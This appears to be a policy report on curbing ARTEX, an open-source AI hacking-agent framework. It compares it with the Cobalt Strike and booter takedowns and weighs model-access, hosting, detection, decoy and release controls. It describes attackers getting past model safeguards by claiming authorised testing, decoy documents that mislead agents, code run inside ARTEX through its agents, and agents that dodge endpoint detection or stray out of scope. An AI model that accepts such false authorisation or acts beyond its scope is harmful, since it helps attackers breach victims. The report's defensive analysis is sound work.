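Fewer people probably got Shai-Hulud's code than if it had stayed up for months, though nobody has published a count. It is unclear whether GitHub also removed the forks. It could have done so under the same rule, since a copy has no more lawful purpose than the original.

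### The campaign against unlicensed Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets security testers control machines after a break-in, provides the best evidence that copies of an attack tool can be made less common. Its first maker, Strategic Cyber, put it on sale in 2012, charged high fees and vetted buyers. According to Recorded Future, criminals still managed to disable the licence check in the downloadable trial version, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web marketplaces.

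The security company Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share threat information, began a campaign against unlicensed copies. A US court order that year allowed the three to disrupt servers and domain names that criminals were using. Microsoft wrote that it would have to be persistent because people hosted the cracked copies all over the world. In 2024, police forces from several countries joined the campaign with an operation against hundreds of unlicensed installations.

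By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years. Many outlets reported this figure, including The Record in *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, but they all got it from Fortra. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* traces it to a blog post by two Fortra employees, Bob Erdman and Peter Ceelen. It still seems to be the newest figure, and Martin (2026) repeated it on 8 December 2026 in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*.

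The 80% fall is in the number of unauthorised copies that Fortra observed in the wild each day, according to ITPro. These copies are running installations, much like the exposed consoles in the ARTEX scans. Some headlines describe the figure more broadly, as a fall in abuse or malicious use.

A daily count of servers can fall because attackers set up fewer of them or because each one stays up for less time. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) gives some reason to think that shorter server lifetimes had a large effect. It reports that "dwell time" in the United States had dropped to less than a week and credits automated notices to hosting providers for the drop. Dwell time here therefore probably means how long a server stays up after it is detected.

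The number of attack servers online can fall much more than the number of attackers or attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers start 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, so about 500 are online on any given day. If notices to hosting companies cut the life of a server to one week, only about 100 would be online, a fall of 80%, even though attackers would still be starting 100 a week. The notices would still make attacks harder, because attackers would have to keep replacing servers and might lose one in the middle of an attack.

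The figure also doesn't distinguish attackers who switched to another tool from those who gave up, and some attackers may have learned to hide their servers from scans. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it benefits if people believe that criminals are abandoning it. Even so, a change this large over two years is hard to dismiss, and outsiders could observe two of the means behind it, seized domains and suspended servers.

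Fortra had advantages that Autumn-27 lacks. It never gave the public permission to copy Cobalt Strike, so every cracked copy infringes its copyright, whereas the AGPL allows people to redistribute ARTEX. It also had help from Microsoft's lawyers and investigators. Cybersecurity Dive describes the campaign as one of many joint efforts by companies and police against Cobalt Strike abuse, so it is hard to credit the result to any single effort.

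Criminals also miss many of the updates to Cobalt Strike. Cracked copies are usually older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*, so security vendors have time to update their products to recognise them. ARTEX users have less of this problem because they can get updates from the maintained successor.

Fortra can also use licences to control its software. Martin reported that after what Fortra called an "AI-driven" security incident in late 2026, the company took its download server offline, revoked every current licence key and released a version that rejects the old keys. Fortra hasn't disclosed whether anyone stole licensing material. A stolen key wouldn't work with the new version, but these measures would do little to stop someone using a cracked copy that no longer checks for a valid key.

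### Police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns more carefully for booters, which are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In these attacks, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters sometimes charge just a few dollars a month, and a customer needs hardly any technical skill to enter a target.

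In December 2018, police in several countries seized the domain names of 15 booters. At least one came back under a new domain that its operator had registered in advance. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that this domain ranked among the million most popular on the internet three days after the seizure. It concludes that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the machines that booters misuse to amplify traffic probably stayed online.

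*Booting the booters*, a Cambridge study that used five years of attack records, gives somewhat more support to takedowns. It found that widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect, but that attacks fell significantly after individual booters were taken down. Attack numbers took about six weeks to recover from the 2018 seizures.

The police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in the first. Police arrested several people, and the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

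*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four datasets covering two years. Two came from honeypots, decoy machines that record attackers' attempts to misuse them. The third contained 32.9 million attack records from the network company NETSCOUT. The fourth contained the attack totals that 207 booters displayed on their own sites, which the researchers visited every Monday. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, but their findings do not reflect well on the operation.

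They used an interrupted time series, a method for estimating how an event affects something counted regularly. A statistical model estimates the usual trend and seasonal pattern, then how far the weeks after the event depart from them. The published ARTEX counts are too coarse for this method.

| Source of the data | Attacks per week before the first wave | Afterwards | Fall estimated by the model | 95% confidence interval |
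|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | about 45,000 | about 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | about 80,000 | about 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| NETSCOUT (UDP attacks only) | about 100,000 | about 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own totals | about 55 million | about 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

*The percentages are calculated from the regression coefficients in Vu and colleagues. A coefficient b means that the number of attacks is multiplied by e to the power b, so −0.4991 gives 0.607, a fall of 39%.*

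Booters commonly exploit UDP, a protocol for sending data. NETSCOUT's records of attacks using the other main protocol, TCP, showed no significant change, which suggests the first wave affected booters in particular. Vu and colleagues summarise the overall fall as 20% to 40%. The wide intervals in the table mean the true effect could have been much smaller or larger than the central estimates.

The effect lasted six weeks at most, and it may be overestimated because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. None of the four shows a significant effect from the second wave.

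Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. But the returning sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old domains had, which means many customers either didn't find them or didn't trust them. That supports the idea that losing the best-known source matters even when substitutes exist.

Attacks recovered after the sites closed, so the sites' old customers, or new customers, must have found other booters or other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to visit a seized site also tried at least one other, so some customers already knew of other booters. The two booters that reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves of seizures.

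A much cheaper measure had a longer effect in the UK. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

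### Why closing a service differs from removing code

Customers of a booter launch attacks through an account on its website. The software stays on the operator's servers, so when police seize the site, every customer loses access on the same day. Some smaller booters also buy their attack capacity from larger ones, which they contact through automated requests. Vu and colleagues saw these requests to the seized sites fall by about 80% within a week, presumably because the smaller services stopped trying to use them.

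Removing ARTEX from GitHub had no such effect on existing users, so even a successful withdrawal would have slowed the tool's growth rather than caused a sudden dip like the one in the DDoS data. Slower growth is much harder to detect.

Many ARTEX installations depend on an outside company for the language model, but their operators can change suppliers, so no single company can switch off every copy.

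Restoring a service is also harder than restoring code. The operator of a seized booter needs a new domain and working servers, and must tell customers where to go while avoiding the police. A person with a clone of ARTEX only has to post it again. But the booter's operator has a strong reason to come back because the service earns money, while most people with a clone have no income from it to protect.

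The difference isn't absolute, because a service also runs on code. Among the 23 booters that didn't return after the first wave, the operators of two openly advertised their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. A buyer could use that code to start a new booter, even if police had closed the original website and arrested its owner.

If seizures and arrests disrupted booter services for at most six weeks, even though those services had a central point of failure, then one developer's withdrawal of ARTEX probably did not have a larger effect on total use. A larger effect is still possible, because the booter market was mature and its customers knew of alternatives, while ARTEX was ten weeks old and many of its later users had not yet heard of it.

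### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who acted | How long the tool had been public | Did anyone pursue the copies? | Does it need a central service? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, October 2026 | Its developer | 74 days | No known effort | No, apart from a language model | 7,596 of 8,427 exposed consoles first appeared after the withdrawal |
| CyberStrikeAI, November 2026 | ThreatBook, its new owner | Just over a year | No known effort beyond a warning | No, apart from a language model | Forks still available four days later; no later count of consoles |
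| Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Apparently GitHub | A day at most | Unclear | No | People had already made multiple forks |
| Cobalt Strike, from 2023 | Its vendor, Microsoft, Health-ISAC, a US court and police | On sale for 11 years | Yes, by going after running servers | No | 80% fewer unauthorised copies seen daily after two years, according to the vendor |
| Booters, 2022 and 2023 | Police in several countries | The services were public but their code generally wasn't | Police seized some returning sites | Yes | Attacks fell 20% to 40% for up to six weeks; no clear effect from the second wave |

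*The ARTEX counts are Intezer's, as reported by The Hacker News.*

Copies survived all three removals of open code. Given how GitHub treats forks, this was to be expected, and copies would probably survive a fourth removal too. The Shai-Hulud case also suggests that quick removal can limit the number of copies but can't be relied on to prevent them, at least when people are already watching the code's authors.

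The last column can't be used to rank the measures by success because Fortra counted running copies, Vu and colleagues counted attacks, and there is no count for CyberStrikeAI or Shai-Hulud after their removal. A 40% fall in attacks could help victims more than an 80% fall in visible servers.

Cobalt Strike is the only case with a reported reduction that lasted for years, and the only one in which anybody persistently pursued running copies. That pursuit may have caused the reduction, but Cobalt Strike was also the only proprietary program, it had a wealthy owner, and attackers had other tools to move to. One case isn't enough to establish which of these factors mattered most, or whether the same effort would work against code that people may lawfully share.

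The choice of cases probably makes removal look less effective than it is, because a withdrawal attracts attention when copies spread afterwards. If a developer deleted an obscure attack tool before anyone had cloned it, hardly anyone would notice, and there would be no report to include in the table.

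## Controls that act on something other than the code

A copy of ARTEX can't attack anyone by itself. The operator also needs a language model, a server, and a target with weaknesses that the agents can find. The installation has its own flaws. Companies, police and defenders can act on all of these without removing any copies of the code.

### Access to language models

ARTEX's agents stop when their model stops responding. A model provider can close an operator's account or train the model to refuse work that looks like a break-in, but the operator can then connect a different model.

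The attacker who targeted South Korean banks ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays CrowdStrike's findings. GLM and Grok ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which can work with other companies' models. Some of the activity that headlines attributed to Claude may therefore never have reached Anthropic.

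A provider that does receive the requests can learn a lot from them. According to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell Korean breach data, which few authorised testers would need to know. Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment, and it is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek closed any accounts connected with ARTEX.

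Resellers make it harder to know whose account to close. CrowdStrike thought the South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models. In that case, DeepSeek would have seen requests from one large customer, and cutting that customer off would also have affected everyone else who bought from it. Poireault mentions 43 hosts with sharing or reselling software, about 3% of those in Censys's count. The true share of operators who use such services is probably higher, because the count misses anyone who buys from a reseller elsewhere. The software also has ordinary uses; a team of testers, for example, might install it to share one account.

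Providers have no control over a model that runs on someone else's machine. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without an account. The hardware is expensive, which may be why the attackers in the best-documented cases used commercial services for at least some of their work. But other companies can host an open-weight model, so an operator banned by one can switch to another.

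Heavy use could still attract a provider's attention. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group linked to China that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for planning alone in a single intrusion. A busy software company might use as many, so providers would have to treat high volume as a reason for a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

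The provider has to decide whether the customer has permission to attack the target, which the requests may not show. CrowdStrike examined four other hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A real tester would make the same claim, so a model that always accepts it will help criminals, but rejecting it every time would make the model useless for penetration tests.

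Tracebit's experiment suggests that the models' own refusals may do little to stop ARTEX. In Tracebit's undefended cloud account, ARTEX agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs. If Tracebit ran each of its six models ten times, every model, including two from OpenAI, succeeded at least eight times. However, Tracebit owned the account and may have had special access for security research, so the models might refuse an ordinary customer more often.

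Providers could ask customers to prove who they are and that they control the systems they want to test. This would make it harder to lie about authorisation, but authorised testers would have to reveal their clients to a model company and perhaps wait for approval. Small firms and independent researchers would probably find it hardest to qualify. Some of them would switch to open-weight models, and so would the attackers.

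Account closures are therefore most useful for interrupting a particular campaign. They could also raise attackers' costs, though perhaps not by enough to matter. If switching to a reseller doubled the price of a $300 campaign (invented numbers), $600 would still be very little for access to a bank.

### Server hosting

Most exposed consoles run on rented servers, so a hosting company can suspend an installation no matter which fork it came from. If each of the two large blocks in Censys's snapshot had a single customer, closing two accounts would have taken about 44% of the visible consoles offline in early November. But those customers seem to install ARTEX automatically, so they could probably rebuild quickly with another company.

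Hosting companies would have to work fast, because the median console stayed reachable for eight days. If scanners took two days to find each console and hosting companies took another week to investigate, more than half of the consoles would already be gone. The same process would still cut at least three weeks from the life of each of the 1,458 consoles that lasted a month or more. Automated notices like those used in the Cobalt Strike campaign could shorten the delay.

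A single server can attack many organisations before its hosting company acts. From 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew ARTEX, one server attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The server belonged to a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, which broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably a third. Trent reports attacks on more than 200 organisations in those 11 days, while Bot Mutiny gives that number for the whole campaign. A hosting company that took nine days to act would have prevented only the last two days of attacks.

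But suspending a server quickly can deprive investigators of evidence. Vapor Panda's server intermittently exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts from it. Those records presumably helped to identify victims. A hosting company could preserve some of this evidence by copying the disk before it suspends the server, but not whatever the attackers might have revealed later.

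A hosting company has to decide which customers are attackers. A console alone is weak evidence, since researchers and authorised testers run many of them. Poireault reported that Censys found 32 ARTEX hosts with public folders containing tools for controlling machines after a break-in. Such a folder gives the company a better reason to question the customer, but an authorised tester may have the same tools.

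The main risk for testers is losing a server in the middle of a job. Before it acts, a hosting company could ask for the client's written permission for the test, which honest testers should have ready, but asking would also alert an attacker, who could then move. Some hosting companies ignore complaints. Careful operators also hide their consoles or send their traffic through other people's hacked devices, so the address that a victim records may not lead to the server.

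### Why lists of addresses and files go out of date

Organisations can defend themselves without help from a model provider or hosting company. Many start with a list of indicators, which are internet addresses, domain names and file hashes that others have seen in attacks, and use security software to block anything on it.

File hashes work well when an intruder installs the same malicious program on many victims' machines, but ARTEX stays on the operator's server. The victim sees web requests, logins and commands. The agents may put other files on a machine, but those can differ between victims, and a hash of code written for one victim is of little use to another. Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, warned in November that agents had written malicious code during attacks to evade security software, The Hacker News reported.

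Blocking addresses works only slightly longer, since ReversingLabs found agents replacing blocked ones within minutes. The Hacker News still recommends checking old logs for published indicators. Blocking an address that an attacker abandoned in October can't stop an attack in December, but finding it in old logs may reveal a break-in that nobody noticed at the time.

Behaviour carries over better from one fork to the next. The Hacker News gives the examples of login attempts exactly one second apart and an application that grants itself new credentials. The timing is easy to look for, but a fork's maintainer could easily change it. An attacker would find it harder to do without new credentials, because they keep access open after the victim changes a password. An alert for new credentials would also catch CyberStrikeAI, or an intruder who uses no AI.

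Huntress found other signs specific to ARTEX, including odd text strings and internal task numbers that the agents leave behind. These are useful as long as operators use unmodified copies, but their absence doesn't mean an organisation is safe.

### Catching and slowing the agents

ARTEX's speed makes it noisy. Tracebit cites several cases from Google's incident responders. In one, an agent produced 240 log entries while trying to take control of a server through its database. Another agent listed more than 110,000 accounts, computers and other records from a company's central directory, and a third used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees.

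Defenders may not respond in time even to a noisy attack, because a large company's logs may hold millions of entries from the same hour. In Google's cases, one attacker took about four hours to get from a first compromised account to deep access, and in one instance only 15 minutes. A company whose staff read alerts the next morning would have been too late both times. Google warns that detecting an attack quickly does little good if the attacker still reaches the objective.

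Decoys can help with both problems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so a single alert is worth investigating. Tracebit's nine traps were also meant to mislead the agents. One was a fake test report that described truly vulnerable systems as decoys, which gave the agents a reason to leave them alone. The results varied by model:

| Model | Median time to first alert | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
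|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none reached |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

*Results with all nine traps in place, from Tracebit. The times to an objective include only the runs that reached one.*

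For the five models that succeeded at least once, the gap between the two medians ranges from about 11 to 46 minutes, which is roughly how long a defender would have to disable the stolen account. The estimate is rough because four of the five models succeeded only once or twice, and GPT-5.6 Cyber's 11 minutes comes from a single successful run. The agents started inside the account with limited permissions, so the experiment doesn't test whether anything would have kept them out.

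GLM-5.3 reached an objective in more than half of its runs despite the traps, so how well they work depends heavily on the model. Attackers can also read Tracebit's results, and may choose their models accordingly or warn their agents about misleading documents. The alerts would probably be harder to defeat than the deception, since an agent that searches widely is likely to touch a decoy eventually.

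Ordinary protection also has gaps that agents can find. Trent wrote that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided machines with endpoint detection software, which monitors a computer for suspicious activity. If a company protects, say, 95 of its 100 servers, agents that behave this way will concentrate on the other five.

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident response company Mandiant, explains how to prevent and repair intrusions by agentic frameworks in general. CSIRT Italia warned that agents can combine several minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack. A company that fixes only the flaws with the highest severity scores may therefore still be open to attack.

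For small offices, Xcelcor's *ArtexPot hacks back the ARTEX AI tool* (2026) recommends the FBI's advice on ARTEX and suggests checking which systems are on the internet and locking down their administration pages. This old advice works against agents for the same reason it works against people. It also does almost no harm to authorised testers, who may find it harder to get in, because their clients are paying to learn how hard it is.

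The main weakness is that every organisation has to do the work itself. A hosting company can stop attacks on hundreds of targets by suspending one server, whereas a well-defended bank mostly protects itself and its customers. The South Korean attacker got in through less carefully tested supporting systems, and many companies have plenty of those. Faster attacks also leave less time for repairs. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen attackers adopt multi-agent frameworks to speed up their intrusions.

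### Turning ARTEX's flaws against its operators

In laboratory tests, NebuSec and Baldur Security ran their own code inside ARTEX. In principle, a target could defend itself more aggressively by doing the same to identify an attacker or shut down the attacker's installation.

In Baldur's test, Joensen found ARTEX's console, its keys and its stored data in the same container as the agents' tools, so anyone who got into it could read the operator's secrets, copy the data and stop the console. Attempts to manipulate the agents don't always work, however. The Hacker News reported that NebuSec also made 17 attempts of another kind, all of which failed. Baldur's agent at first recognised the trap and refused to run the code.

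It is unclear whether any fork has fixed the flaws. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec tested version 0.3.15. The program file in Joensen's installation is dated 25 November, so the flaw was probably still present in a copy built about seven weeks after the withdrawal. But the date doesn't show how old the underlying code was, and neither test covers every fork.

Both companies published their work on 28 November, so maintainers now have a good reason to fix the flaws. A fork could move the agents' tools into a separate container that does not hold the operator's passwords. An agent might still run hostile code there, but the code would have access to much less. Joensen says that several open-source testing tools, including Strix, already do this properly, so the remedy is well known. Any defence that depends on these flaws could therefore soon stop working, at least against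 operators who update their copies.

It also has a serious legal problem. Setting up a decoy on one's own network is generally lawful, but running code on somebody else's machine without permission usually isn't, even if that machine attacked first. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and neither contains a general exception for victims. Xcelcor tells small offices not to try it.

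Such laws have practical reasons. The server might belong to a company the attacker has hacked, or to an authorised tester whose agents strayed out of scope, as Baldur's did. A victim who struck back at that tester could expose another client's weaknesses or delete evidence. The console may also hold data stolen from other victims, which the person striking back has no right to copy.

Police can sometimes get a court's permission to do things a victim can't. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to remove attackers' tools from hacked Exchange servers without asking the owners first. A similar order could perhaps let investigators use ARTEX's flaws against a known attacker. Getting the order would take time, and a US order may have no legal force where the attacker's server is located.

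Wasting an attacker's effort is less risky. Joensen also got ARTEX to attack its own installation, which wasted paid model requests. The company did this by publishing misleading information about its own systems, without taking control of anyone else's. But model costs are so low that the attacker's loss would usually be small.

The flaws matter more for authorised testers, who hold their clients' secrets and can't assume that every system they test is harmless. David recommends giving each task a disposable, isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords. This takes extra work, but a careful tester would need it for any agent that runs commands.

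### Choices before release

All of these measures deal with code that is already public. Autumn-27 had more control before 26 July, because no one else had ARTEX and withholding it would have applied to every copy.

The original ARTEX relied on a disclaimer on its GitHub page, which said the tool was for personal learning, code research and local checks, and shouldn't be used for real tests of online systems, Claims Journal reported. This is stricter than the purpose Autumn-27 gave in October, helping organisations test their security, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Neither wording could stop anyone from misusing the tool. CyberStrikeAI's page also told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test, and attackers used it anyway.

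Autumn-27 could have kept the code private and run ARTEX as a hosted service. Customers would log in, name a target and prove that they control it. The developer could then close a criminal's account and fix flaws for everyone at once. Authorised testers would have to pay for the service and trust a pseudonymous developer with a list of their clients' weaknesses. A break-in at the service would expose every client on it.

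Vetted access is a compromise in which approved customers get a copy to run themselves. Clients' data stays with the tester, but any customer can leak the program, and criminals may crack it, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Leaked copies would at least be unlawful, so the developer could make copyright claims that they would waive under an open-source licence. A company with paying customers can hire staff to do the vetting, but a lone developer who publishes a free project in their spare time probably can't.

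Delaying publication would hinder testers less. A developer could give security companies a private copy a month or two early, so they could learn how the agents behave and prepare alerts. The delay would be most useful for individual capabilities. The successor's maintainer added the PHP2Shell skill on the day PHP released its fixes. Waiting a few weeks would have given more organisations time to install them, but it wouldn't have helped the millions of services on PHP versions that will never get a fix.

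Safer defaults would need no delay. The original ARTEX could have kept its console off the public internet and blocked commands aimed at systems outside the agreed scope. A criminal could remove the scope check from an open-source copy, but it would still have helped honest testers, and both measures would have protected their clients.

The argument for publishing anyway is that defenders learn from open tools, as Café Security Research did from ARTEX's source code. Open code also lets a tester who can't afford commercial software check what the agents will do before using them on a client's network. But giving a few dozen laboratories early access could have provided much of the research benefit.

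Withholding ARTEX would not have stopped attackers from using AI agents. The four groups that CrowdStrike examined were running attacks from May, before ARTEX existed, and all had found ways to run their campaigns autonomously for relatively long periods. Two had built sophisticated software to guide their models. The other two showed less skill but still broke into several targets. Without ARTEX, some later operators would have used PentAGI or Cairn, which were also available, and others might not have bothered.

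It is hard to say how many belong in each group, and a developer deciding whether to publish would have known even less. Given that uncertainty, the order of decisions matters because a developer can't take back copies of open code. Starting with vetted access makes some testers wait, but the developer can still open the code a few months later if little misuse appears.
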